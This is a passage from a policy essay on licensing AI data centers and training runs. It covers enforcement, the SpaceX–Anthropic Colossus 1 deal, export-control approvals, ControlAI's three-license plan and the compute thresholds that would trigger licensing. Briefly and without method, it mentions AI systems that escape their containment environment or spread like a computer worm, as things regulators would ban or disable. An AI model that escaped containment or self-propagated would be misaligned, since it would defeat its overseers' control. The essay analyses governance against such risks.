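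Providers could also keep records without constantly reporting them to the government. In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have a provider share its records only if it found a violation or the government made a lawful demand. They would require automatic reports only for events such as very large training runs. Limiting reports protects customers' privacy, but the regulator often has to depend on the provider to notice a problem.

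The United States began building such a system in 2023. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the checks to domestic customers that use frontier-scale compute. The department published a draft rule in January 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

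None of this works as intended when the operator and the developer are the same company. Heim and colleagues say that a company should not escape the rules by calling its computing "internal". But the company would then be checking itself, so the regulator would need its own inspectors on site or an independent auditor.

### What happens after a breach

If an inspector found several thousand undeclared chips, or a tenant whose identity nobody had verified, the regulator could begin with a fine and a deadline to correct the problem. If that failed, it could bar the operator from taking new tenants or hosting large training runs, then suspend operations in part of the facility, and finally revoke the license and close the site.

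When the tenant is at fault, the regulator can order the operator to limit or end the tenant's access. The operator would have a strong reason to obey because its own license would be at risk. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could refuse to run an unlicensed model or disable an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm.

Closing a whole site would be much harder to justify, because it could cut off tenants that had followed every rule. A facility license therefore needs conditions that a regulator can enforce against one tenant or one part of the building.

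Disconnecting a tenant also works better for stopping a training run than for withdrawing a finished model. Microsoft noted that running GPT-4 took a lot of computing power but did not need the same highly specialized infrastructure as building it. It also warned that moving a model's weights between countries was trivial. A tenant that lost access to one data center could soon resume service from another if it had a copy of its weights and spare capacity there. An order to stop a model would have to go to every licensed operator that might host it, and would have no force in countries without a similar law.

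### Who holds the license in Memphis

A regulator also has to decide which company needs the license. This is simple when one company owns the building and chips and trains its own models there. The Colossus 1 data center in Memphis became a harder case in 2026.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI that February. On May 6, its AI subsidiary, SpaceXAI, announced in *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) that it would give Anthropic access to Colossus 1. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says the agreement covered all of the site's compute capacity, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs. Anthropic planned to use it to serve more of its subscribers. The main responsibilities on that date were as follows.

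| Part of the data center | Company | What it could control |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | An affiliate of Phoenix Investors | The lease of the property |
| Machines and their operation | SpaceX's AI subsidiary | Power, network connections and access |
| Work done on the machines | Anthropic | The models, their testing and their users |

The landlord would be a poor choice of license holder, since it does not run the machines and has no reason to know what they are used for. On May 23, Phoenix Investors (2026) announced that its affiliate had sold the land and building to a SpaceX subsidiary for $185 million. If the license had belonged to the building's owner, the sale would have required a new license, even though the operator and tenant did not change.

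Chip ownership is not a reliable guide either. IBTimes UK's *Musk's Net Worth Nears $500B Again* described a plan for a special company, organized by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI for a second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. A financing company like this would be an odd one to inspect, because it may have no engineers or security staff.

Whoever decides what runs on a data center's machines and can switch them off should need the license, even if someone else legally owns the machines. *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an xAI subsidiary sold GPUs to Valor and leased them back for use in its own data centers. SpaceX's auditor, PwC, refused to treat this as a real sale because the subsidiary had kept effective control of the chips. PwC was deciding how to record a debt, but a licensing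 law could use much the same test.

Under this approach, SpaceX's AI subsidiary would hold the license for Colossus 1. Heim and colleagues similarly focus more on the legal entities that own and operate data centers than on the buildings. The license could still list each site separately, so that the regulator could suspend one site without closing the operator's whole business.

A license would also have to name the right company within the group. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the two companies' financial filings, identifies Anthropic's contracting partner as SpaceX.AI LLC. A different subsidiary signed the chip leases, and SpaceX guaranteed the payments. A regulator could ask for a similar guarantee, so that the parent company would have to pay fines and fund security if the license holder had little money.

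The license would also need rules for changes of tenant. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reports that Musk said he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic because his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. The site went from training its operator's models to running a competitor's service, and Anthropic expected to have the capacity within a month. If the operator had to report such a change only once a year, the regulator might learn about it long after it happened.

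#### The operator's conflicts of interest

It is harder to rely on an operator to check its tenant when the two depend on each other for money. Cape Fear Advisors found that a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. An operator that reported a customer of this size might risk a third of its revenue. A license would need a penalty for failing to report that outweighs that risk, such as allowing the regulator to suspend the operator's own training runs.

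The operator may also compete with its tenants. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a SpaceX filing from May showing that the company's agreements with Anthropic covered capacity at both Colossus sites. SpaceX was then using Colossus 2 to train its own model, Grok 5. If the law required SpaceX to examine Anthropic's work closely, SpaceX might learn a rival's valuable secrets. Tenants would have good reason to insist that the operator collect only basic technical data and leave closer inspection to the government.

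Musk has claimed a private power similar to revoking a license. He wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the compute if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity." Willison commented that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, which made the deal a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic. A licensing law could make the grounds for cutting off a customer public and let the customer appeal.

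The law would also have to take priority over private contracts. Cape Fear Advisors reported that by October, SpaceX and Anthropic had agreed to initial periods, ending in January and March 2027, during which neither could cancel. Many contracts already make an exception for government orders, but a licensing law should still make clear that an operator does not owe its tenant damages for obeying the regulator.

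### What an operator can learn about a tenant's work

An operator knows a fair amount about its customers without reading their data. It has to bill them, so it knows how many chips they use and for how long. It also has basic technical data on how its hardware is working. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use this information to distinguish a large training run from inference and estimate how much compute each used. They add that customers might try to disguise their work, so the methods would have to be hard to evade.

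An operator cannot currently verify what data a tenant is training on, or whether the tenant has run a particular safety test, unless the tenant gives it direct access to code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which processes data in a protected part of the hardware that the operator can't look into, will eventually help. With further research, it might let a tenant prove a specific fact, such as having run a required test, without revealing the model.

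Even a perfect record of computing use would leave out most of what matters for safety. Two tenants could each train a model of the same size on the same number of chips for three months. One might remove dangerous material from its training data, teach the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and test it thoroughly, while the other does none of this. The extra work might use only a small share of the first tenant's compute, so the operator's records for the two could look almost identical.

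A single operator may also see only part of what a developer does. Besides its deal with SpaceX, Anthropic listed agreements for computing capacity with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, with Microsoft and Nvidia, and with the data center company Fluidstack. It could train a model with one provider and run it with several others. Each provider might meet every condition of its license without knowing how the model had behaved elsewhere.

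A facility license is therefore little evidence that a model is safe. If an operator has to refuse tenants without a model license, whoever issues that license judges whether the model is safe. Without a model license, the operator could confirm that the tenant is who it claims to be, that it is training a large model, and that outsiders would have trouble stealing the model.

Those checks are still worth having, because better security makes it harder for a hostile government to steal a model, whether or not anyone has tested it. The license would also give the government an accurate list of large data centers and a contact at each one who can turn off the machines. Licensing data centers seems a good way to support other rules and prepare for emergencies, but a weak substitute for examining the models.

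### American approval for data centers abroad

The US government has come closest to licensing data centers through its chip export controls. In October 2024, the Commerce Department created a status called Data Center Validated End User. Suppliers could send advanced American chips to an approved data center abroad without a separate export license for each shipment.

Applicants had to give the US government information about their customers and their physical and computer security, and agree to let its officials visit. A committee from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, decided whether to approve them. The host country's government might also have to give assurances about how the data center would use the technology. Approved operators had to keep records and send the US government regular reports.

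The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have expanded this into a worldwide system. It would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, but exempted the United States and 18 close allies. Data center operators could have applied for one of two approvals that would have let them import more.

A *universal* approval was for companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies. It would have let them build data centers in most of the world without seeking permission for each one. In return, they would have had to keep at least 75% of their advanced AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies would also have had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

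A *national* approval was for a company operating in a particular country. Companies based outside the allied group could get one, unless they were from China or another country under a US arms embargo. The approval came with a cap that rose over time, to the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years. Both kinds of approval required strict security.

In May 2025, two days before companies would have had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged US relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Those objections mostly concern limits on whole countries, which a domestic facility license would not need, though it would face the same complaint about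 burdening companies.

The Export Administration Regulations currently require a license to send the most advanced chips to China and many other countries, including much of the Middle East. The administration has used that power to set conditions for individual buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 the department began considering sales of somewhat less powerful chips to China case by case. One condition was that buyers check their own customers to prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.

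This experience suggests that a government can write detailed security conditions for data centers and attach them to a permission that operators badly want. But export approvals are mainly meant to keep chips and models away from rival countries, and they don't establish whether the models are safe. The government also has less power once the chips arrive. It can refuse to approve more exports and may be able to punish the company, but it can't easily shut down a data center in another country. A regulator with authority over a domestic data center could shut it down more easily.

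### Licensing data centers or banning them

A ban would stop companies from building new data centers, whatever conditions they were willing to meet. The idea has some political support in the United States, where Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers in December 2025.

ControlAI opposes such a ban, though its own plan includes licenses for data centers. Leahy and Alfour explain in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that the group's main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to outcompete humanity, and that a ban on construction in the United States would not prevent it.

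Companies could put more money into better algorithms and run the results in data centers they already have. Leahy and Alfour cite AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 originally, while training an equivalent now costs about $73. Part of this fall comes from better chips, but companies could also put those in old buildings, so it hardly helps the case for a ban. American companies could also build abroad, and foreign ones such as Alibaba, which is openly pursuing superintelligence, would be free to continue.

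Leahy and Alfour also see a ban by one country as unilateral disarmament. Computing power is useful for science, business and war, so by acting alone the United States would give up some of its strength in the hope that China would do the same. They recommend international agreements that take effect only after enough countries have joined and that include inspections and penalties for violations.

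A license would avoid some of these problems. It could cover existing data centers and any new chips that operators install in them, which a ban on construction would miss. It would also let the country's computing capacity keep growing, so it would give up much less economic and military strength than a ban. But licenses would share two of the ban's weaknesses. A US facility license could not control a data center in another country, and a fixed capacity threshold would miss more of the dangerous work as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for training.

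Many people who want to stop new data centers are more worried about electricity bills, pollution and water than about superintelligence. ControlAI does not address those concerns in its argument. E&E News reported that Musk has also faced criticism in Memphis for delaying a promised water recycling plant, which leaves the data center cooled with the city's drinking water. An AI license that covered only security and tenants would do nothing about this, so local opponents might still prefer a ban.

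A licensing requirement can also become a ban that Congress never voted for. If the conditions are impossible to meet, or the regulator never reaches a decision, nobody can build.

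## Proposals that license both

Microsoft's 2023 paper paired a license for models with one for data centers. Several other plans combine licenses in a similar way. The best known is ControlAI's, which people often describe as a plan to license AI models, though it also covers data centers.

### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the Trump administration as it prepared its AI Action Plan, recommended a new regulator that would issue three kinds of license:

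- A *training license*, for developers that want to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Applicants would submit a detailed plan for managing the risks of developing and deploying the model, including how they would shut down a system that proved too dangerous.
- A *compute license*, for cloud companies and data centers operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. They would have to track their hardware and run know-your-customer checks.
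- An *application license*, for developers that want to build a product on a licensed model. They would declare what the product is for and which sectors will use it. Approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled one that already had a license and added no significant capabilities.

The training license is a kind of model license, and the compute license is a facility license. The application license covers companies even if they neither train large models nor own a data center. ControlAI included it partly to stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model while seeking approval for only one narrow use. The license would also bring a model back to the regulator when someone modified it to be more capable.

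The regulator would ban some kinds of AI outright, with no option to license them. These are systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape the environment they are meant to stay in, or improve other AI systems, and potentially dangerous systems that lack a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The bans would apply even to models below the training threshold. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments in general, would let the regulator respond to a violation by revoking the developer's licenses, deleting its systems and pursuing criminal charges.

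The licenses are part of *A Narrow Path*, a plan ControlAI first published in 2024 that aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the April 2025 version with seven other proposals for international control of AI. It lists the same two licensing thresholds for the plan, along with an application license and know-your-customer checks by compute providers. The plan would also prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP and computing speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. In the comparison, *A Narrow Path* is the only proposal that combines licenses for developers or users with customer checks by compute providers.

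The plan has a gap at release, because a developer applies for the training license before there is a model to test. The application license might fill the gap if a developer needed one for its own chatbot. ControlAI's wording, "developers seeking to develop applications using a licensed model", could include the company that trained the model, but it seems to refer to other companies.

### Other ways to combine licenses

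*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, a policy paper written just after GPT-4 came out, proposes separate licenses for hardware, for creating powerful AI, and for its "proliferation", meaning any release to users or the public. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from the Institute for Law and AI, uses the same division.

The paper links the licenses because a government will struggle to control releases unless it knows who is training powerful models, since anyone can upload a model anonymously. It will struggle to find that out without knowing who has the chips. But tracking chips isn't enough, because the danger comes from what people do with them. A determined developer might also train a model in segments, each too small to need a license. The paper would therefore require a review before release for any model above a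 set size or capability, however it was made.

The Center for AI Policy went further and proposed four permits in the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill for members of Congress to adapt. According to *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a section-by-section commentary, the permits cover hardware, training, possession of a model's weights, and deployment. The weights permit deals with the period when a model exists but nobody outside the company can use it. The holder would have to show how it would prevent theft and keep the weights away from anyone without a permit.

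The same bill ties its strictest duties to what a model can do. A developer using at least 10²⁴ FLOP would have to register its training plan and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of several specified benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training, because the model would now be in the category that needs permits. This should catch a model that is more capable than its size suggests, provided the benchmarks measure the right abilities.

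Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, proposes building much of the control into the chips. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he describes chips that can do only a limited amount of work before they need new permission. A remote authority could turn off a model by withholding that permission. In the essay's *Appendixes*, he proposes applying this to tightly connected clusters capable of more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

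Aguirre would require developers to register a system before training it if it is strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to have their safety plan approved if it is strong in all three. Aguirre would also prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP and running a model faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The second limit applies to how fast an AI system runs, whereas ControlAI's 10¹⁷ FLOP/s refers to the capacity of a data center, so the two are not directly comparable.

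| Proposal | Computing | Training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | License above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | License above 10²⁵ FLOP | License for applications; the developer's own release is unclear |
| *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* | License for more than about 1,000 advanced chips | License above 10²⁷ bit operations (a smaller unit than FLOP) | License to release, with stricter terms for publishing the weights |
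| Center for AI Policy, 2024 bill | Permit for a particular set of machines | Permit for high-concern systems | Separate permits to hold the weights and to deploy |
| Keep the Future Human | Repeated permission for clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Registration or approval, depending on abilities | Safety case, depending on abilities |

LawAI also expects that a full system would need a new US law, but federal purchasing offers a partial shortcut. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* suggests that the government could require its contractors and their customers to comply with the licensing rules. The government is a major customer of a few hardware and cloud companies, so the rules would reach many of the AI developers that depend on those companies. According to the paper, this would probably take at least two years. It would also miss developers with no link to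 a federal contractor.

### One training run under linked licenses

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) uses Microsoft and OpenAI to illustrate linked licenses. Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model in them and another to deploy it. The details would depend on the law, but ControlAI's plan and similar designs suggest how licensing might work for a large training run.

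Suppose a developer wants to rent several thousand chips for three months. The data center's operator first needs a compute license. To get one, the operator has to prove that it can account for its chips, identify its customers and keep thieves out.

The developer then applies for a training license. Its risk plan depends heavily on the data center's operator. The plan might require, for example, that the operator be able to stop the run within ten minutes and that the building be secure enough to keep anyone from stealing the half-trained model. The developer would therefore need to name the data center in its application, and the regulator would rely on its earlier inspection of the site.

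Before giving the developer access to the machines, the operator confirms with the regulator that the training license is genuine. The operator can then use its billing records to count the developer's total FLOP, as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes. If the license limits the size of the run, the operator can warn the regulator as the developer approaches that limit.

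Once training ends, the designs with a release license require the developer to show that the model is safe enough. The operator's records could help here too, by showing whether the developer trained the model much more after testing it.

Finally, a software company wants to use the model to help hospitals decide which patients to see first. It requests an application license and declares the purpose and sector. The AI regulator can rely on what it already knows about the model and concentrate on what the company has changed. The company would still need any approval that health regulators require.

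### When one license is revoked

If the regulator revokes the operator's license, perhaps because inspectors found undeclared chips, the training run stops even though the developer did nothing wrong. The developer still has a training license, but it names a data center that can no longer be used. To resume training, the developer would have to copy the half-trained model to another licensed site and get the training license amended. Moving the model creates a new opportunity for theft, so the regulator might prefer to let the run finish under supervision while barring the operator from taking new customers.

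Revoking the developer's training license does less damage to the data center, because the operator disconnects only one customer and the others carry on. ControlAI does not specify what would happen to finished products. An application license is for building on a licensed model, so the hospital software company might lose its permission because of a violation by a developer it has no control over. Limiting the penalty to new training would avoid this.

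Revoking the application license affects the fewest people. The software company has to withdraw its product. If the company uses the model through the developer's service, the developer can close the company's account. If the company has its own copy of the weights, the regulator would have to go to whichever data center is running them.

### The gain and the costs

The main benefit of linking the licenses is that a developer that wants to break the rules has to deceive the regulator and also either deceive the data center operator or persuade it to cooperate. An operator that cooperates risks its own license.

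Suppose, for illustration, that checks on the developer miss 20% of violations and checks by the operator miss 30%. If the two fail independently, only 6% of violations will escape both. But they may well fail together. The operator might rely on documents the developer supplied, or depend on the developer for a third of its revenue, as SpaceX reportedly does on Anthropic. If the developer owns the data center, the operator's checks may add almost nothing.

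The same arithmetic works against honest applicants. If a project needs four permits and has a 90% chance of getting each, it has about a 66% chance of getting all four, again assuming the decisions are independent. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, a company would also have to reapply whenever it substantially changed its hardware, its model or its user base. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* accepts that each stage has its own risks, but warns that a developer could spend heavily on training and then be refused permission to deploy for reasons it could not have predicted. The bill lists factors for officials to score, including the applicant's reputation, but sets no passing score.

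Giving officials this much discretion could let them favor insiders or punish companies they dislike. The commentary acknowledges that companies can exploit the alternative, fixed rules that leave no room for judgment. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) moved to permits based on independent private audits. That might make decisions more predictable, but someone would have to make sure that auditors didn't go easy on the companies.

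Duplicate review is easier to reduce. Smith wants cybersecurity requirements at every stage, which could mean that several reviewers inspect the same locks and networks. The regulator could accept a recent facility inspection as proof of the building's security and ask the developer only about its own staff and software. Smith also raises the possibility of a single license with conditions that apply from before training through deployment. This would reduce paperwork, but if only the developer held the license, the regulator could not penalize the data center operator by revoking it.

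Conflicting decisions are more likely if different agencies issue the licenses. ControlAI would put all three under one regulator, and *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* also recommends a single agency, mainly so that it can build enough expertise. Some conflicts would remain. A health regulator might approve a hospital tool that the AI regulator rejects. Under the 2024 bill, an operator that added many chips during a training run might have to wait for a new hardware permit even though the developer's training permit was still valid.

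Sharing the checks can also make it unclear who is responsible for an accident. The developer could point out that the regulator had approved its plan, and the operator could say that it had confirmed the license. The law should hold each company responsible for what it controls, the operator for a missed identity check and the developer for a misleading safety test.

Aguirre proposes joint and several liability for the most dangerous systems. An injured person could claim the full damages from any one responsible party, and the parties would then divide the cost among themselves. This would spare victims a long argument about who was to blame. But if courts counted the data center's operator as a responsible party, the operator would want to examine its tenants' models closely, even when the tenants are its rivals.

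### Whether the regulator can be independent

Linked licenses concentrate a lot of power in one regulator. ControlAI wants the American regulator to be independent and led by commissioners who serve staggered terms. The president would nominate the commissioners, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of seats. The agency would be outside the Commerce Department, though ControlAI accepts in a footnote that policymakers might leave it there or move it to another department, such as Energy.

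ControlAI also suggests funding the regulator through fees from the companies it oversees, which is how the FDA gets part of its budget. With only a handful of frontier developers, each might supply a noticeable share of the regulator's funding. Revoking a license could then cost the regulator revenue, so Congress would need to guarantee its budget when a company stopped paying.

The Trump administration's unpublished framework for testing models, finalized in early August according to the Center for American Progress, shows why a regulator's independence matters in the United States. Under the framework, developers had to deal with officials who answered to the president. ControlAI's commission would be better protected from political pressure, but only if the president could not easily remove its members.

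*A Narrow Path* is meant for many countries and assumes that each can create a regulator that is independent enough from politics. This assumption is a serious weakness in China, where regulators work under the direction of the Communist Party. They can act forcefully, as when they halted the stock market launch of the financial company Ant Group in 2020, days before trading was due to start. But they may not be able to act against a developer that the national leadership wants to succeed.

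Local governments can also undermine enforcement. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected local factories by underreporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials in a province that depends on data centers for growth could similarly underreport chip counts. Linked licenses would be especially vulnerable, because local officials could pressure the operator and the developer at once, and both checks would fail.

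One reply is that a regulator does not have to be independent if outsiders can verify its work. China's nuclear regulators sit within Party-led ministries, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some of the country's civilian facilities. An AI treaty could similarly require competent regulators and outside inspections without asking China to change its political system. But as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. An AI treaty with the same rule would let a country leave out the data centers that most worried other countries.

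Outsiders could also verify data center licenses more easily than developer licenses. Foreign inspectors could count the chips in a Chinese data center without trusting the local regulator's judgment. They would find it much harder to confirm that the regulator had been right to approve a developer's safety plan, especially if China refused to let them examine the model.

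## What the thresholds would catch

Foreign inspectors could count the chips in a data center, but a treaty or law would first have to set the number that requires a license. Lawmakers have mostly chosen training FLOP as the trigger, often combined with company revenue, although a data center's capacity is easier to measure.

### Matching capacity to training

A plan that licenses both training runs and facilities needs two thresholds that fit together. The link between them is how long a run would take in a given facility:

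time in seconds = training FLOP ÷ (capacity in FLOP/s × utilization)

Meta reached roughly 40% utilization (the share of peak speed achieved) when it trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so 40% is a reasonable figure for a large run. An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training.

ControlAI would require a license for facilities above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s. A run at ControlAI's training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take a facility of that size 10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁷ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 7.9 years. At the 2023 executive order's thresholds of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and 10²⁶ FLOP, a cluster of about 100,000 H100s would finish the run in 29 days, as calculated earlier.

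| Capacity | Approximate number of H100s | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

ControlAI's capacity threshold is low enough to catch many harmless facilities. A university, bank or hospital group that owned 100 H100s would have to track its hardware and check its users, even though 100 H100s are far too few to train a frontier model. A low threshold makes it harder to spread a large run across many small sites, but it also requires licenses for many operators who would never try to do that.

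The executive order had the opposite problem. A cluster of 50,000 H100s could have completed a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 58 days without reaching the capacity threshold. The developer would still have had to report the model, but the government would have had no cluster report to compare it with.

A legislator could avoid both problems by choosing the longest run worth worrying about and working backward:

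capacity threshold = training FLOP ÷ (longest run in seconds × utilization)

Reaching a training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 180 days takes a capacity of about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 1,600 H100s. ControlAI could therefore raise its capacity threshold sixteenfold and still license every facility that could finish a covered run within six months. With a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the facility would need about 16,000 H100s. A developer could avoid the capacity threshold by training for longer than six months in a smaller facility, but it would risk ending up with an outdated model.

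### How many models, companies and facilities

The research group Epoch AI identified 33 public models that had probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP, in a list whose newest entries date from about mid-2025. It could not rule out another 22. The 33 came from twelve developers, seven of them American. Epoch AI gave numerical estimates for 25 of the models, and only two of those exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. They were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, a figure Epoch AI labeled speculative.

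The totals must be higher now. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

There is less evidence about a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, training runs become ten times larger in about a year and a half. If the whole field kept up that pace, a few dozen models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026, about as many as exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. The number would be lower if only the richest developers kept up.

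Outsiders can disagree widely about which models a threshold covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* put 10²⁶ FLOP several orders of magnitude above current training runs and concluded that no model had reached it. Yet Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about a fifth of that amount.

The disagreement is possible because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI often had to infer it from a model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and errors of up to fivefold were to be expected. Epoch AI put GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a fivefold error, the true figure could be below 10²⁵ or above 10²⁶. A regulator would therefore need the developer's own records to decide whether a model was covered.

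Companies are easier to count. A threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research spending would probably catch most of the five to ten US frontier developers that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted. Their count is consistent with Epoch AI's list, which includes seven American developers. A revenue threshold works less well by itself, since a supermarket chain can earn more than $500 million a year. It would also miss a well-funded startup that has trained a powerful model but sells nothing yet.

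Spending and training thresholds can cover different companies. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. At $3 an hour, that costs about $208 million. A company could pay for the run and stay below the $1 billion spending threshold if the rest of its AI research cost less than about $800 million.

Facilities are the hardest to count because operators rarely publish complete figures for their chips. But the two capacity thresholds are far enough apart to compare without a full count. If every chip were only as fast as an H100, the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 in Memphis would be enough for about 2,200 facilities at ControlAI's threshold but only two at the executive order's. As a rough guess, the lower threshold would catch thousands of facilities worldwide and the higher one a few dozen. A facility license would create the kind of register needed for a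 more accurate count.

### What counts as training compute

A regulator can estimate the number of operations in a training run in two ways, and Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed actually used, and the running time. The other method multiplies the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the most common kind of language model, that number is about six, with two operations used to make a prediction and four to calculate how to improve it.

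training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Those numbers give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, the same as Epoch AI's figure. If a developer's two estimates were far apart, the regulator would have a reason to investigate.

A compute threshold requires a rule for which work to count. Developers now use existing models to write synthetic data for training new ones, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the compute used to write it should count. They ask the same about training runs that fail partway and restart from a saved copy, and about experimental techniques that turn out to be useless. If future models keep learning after release, ordinary use might count as training too. And if a large licensed model discovers a better design for a small one, someone would have to decide whether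 the small model should have the same legal status.

Reinforcement learning has made the problem more pressing. A model attempts tasks, and the developer's software strengthens the behavior that earns good scores. Training after the initial stage, which is called pretraining, once used about 1% of the total compute. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers estimated the share at 10% to 20% by mid-2025, and many expected it to grow.

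A developer might use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, 2 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data and 1 × 10²⁵ on a failed run. Pretraining and reinforcement learning together come to 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under a threshold of 10²⁶. Adding the synthetic data, but not the failed run, brings the total to 1.15 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that researchers' estimates of training compute have typically covered only the final pretraining run, while the EU AI Act also counts compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model). California's current law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications." It does not mention synthetic data or failed runs, so it is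 unclear whether it would cover the imaginary model.

Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to the released model's parameters, unless a specific exception applies. That seems a sensible default, but they expect new training methods to keep creating hard cases, perhaps within a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that states might interpret the same words differently, so a model would be covered in one state but not another.

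These questions are more urgent under a licensing rule than under a reporting rule, because the developer needs an answer before it starts training. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically settle how much compute to give a model three to four weeks before training. A regulator that received the application then would have less than a month to review it without delaying the run. The developer might also finish pretraining below the threshold and later decide to add enough reinforcement learning to cross it. The licensing rule would have to cover that decision too, or the developer could finish a model above the threshold without applying for a license.

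### Why the same number means less each year

Legislators use training FLOP because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. More pretraining compute has reliably improved models' ability to predict text, but it is much less closely related to particular abilities, such as finding security flaws.

Better algorithms also let developers train equally capable models with less compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that found improvements equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. Recent progress may have been faster. Even at the older rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP about 30 months later with only 10²⁵ FLOP.

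Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* describes some of the methods involved. A "mixture of experts" model sends each input through only some of its parts, which reduces computation. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another, often larger, one. Griffin, a model design from Google DeepMind, performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Training FLOP would fall by about the same proportion under the formula above if the number of parameters stayed the same.

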